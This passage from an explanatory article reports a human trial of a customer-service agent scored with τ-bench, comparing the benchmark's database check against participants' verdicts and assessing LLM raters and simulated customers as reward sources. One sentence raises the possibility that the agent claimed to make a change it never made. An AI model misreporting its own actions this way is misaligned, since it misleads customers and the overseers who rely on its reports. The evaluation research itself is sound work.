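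Some of the 14-point difference may also come from participants who strayed from their instructions, as paid users in Cambridge did. If someone forgets to ask for one of two changes, the database won't match the stored result, however well the agent performed. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-5 screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had made a reasonable effort to play the role. In a check of 51 conversations, 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted were good by human judgment, but it also rejected 6 good ones. Screening may have removed some of the confused or careless behaviour that real customers show.

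### What participants thought of the result

After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed their task. Of the conversations that failed the database check, they judged 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Applied to the 495 conversations, those shares give roughly these numbers:

| | User: successful | User: unsuccessful or partly successful |
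|---|---|---|
| Passed the database check | 211 | 104 |
| Failed the database check | 127 | 53 |

The success rate was 64% by the check and 68% by the users' verdicts. The two measures still differed on 231 conversations, or 47%. Two unrelated measures with the same success rates would differ on about 45%.

The true disagreement is probably lower. Participants could answer in the survey that the agent had clearly explained that company policy prevented it from completing the task, and 81% of the conversations with that answer passed the check. Any such refusals among the 104 passes in the top right are not real disagreements. Even if all 104 were correct refusals, the other 127 conversations would still put the disagreement at 26%, close to the lower of the two Cambridge figures.

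It is harder to tell who was right about those 127 conversations. The check may have rejected a valid solution, or the participant may have forgotten part of the task and been satisfied with the rest. The agent may also have claimed to make a change that it never made. Participants could see traces of the agent's tool calls in the chat window, unlike ordinary customers, but they may not have read or understood them. Known faults in *τ-bench*'s scoring also account for some cases. Zhou and colleagues don't break the 127 down by cause, so the figure doesn't show that the check was wrong about all of them.

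Participants' other ratings, including efficiency, human-likeness and overall score, were also almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed the check. There is therefore no particular reason to expect that training an agent only to pass the check would improve any of them.

A language model's ratings are not an obvious replacement. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. A constant excess would do no harm in a training reward, because it wouldn't change how the conversations rank. A larger problem is that simulated customers were positive about nearly everything. If almost every conversation gets a high reward, the agent can learn little about which ones to repeat, and any remaining differences may reflect the model's biases more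 than the customer's preferences.

Better instructions didn't readily fix the simulators. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and withheld more information at the start, which made it more like people. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before, and its pass rates moved further from the human ones.

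This trial involved one agent, so it can't show how the choice of training reward affects success with people. To compare agents, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing them with simulators on every task and with people on a smaller set, then reporting whether the ranking holds. The smaller set still has to be fairly large, because with 495 conversations per agent and success rates near 64%, two agents have to differ by about 6 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. A human trial of this size couldn't detect a training gap like the 1.3 points between plain success and turn-by-turn credit in the 2022 experiment.
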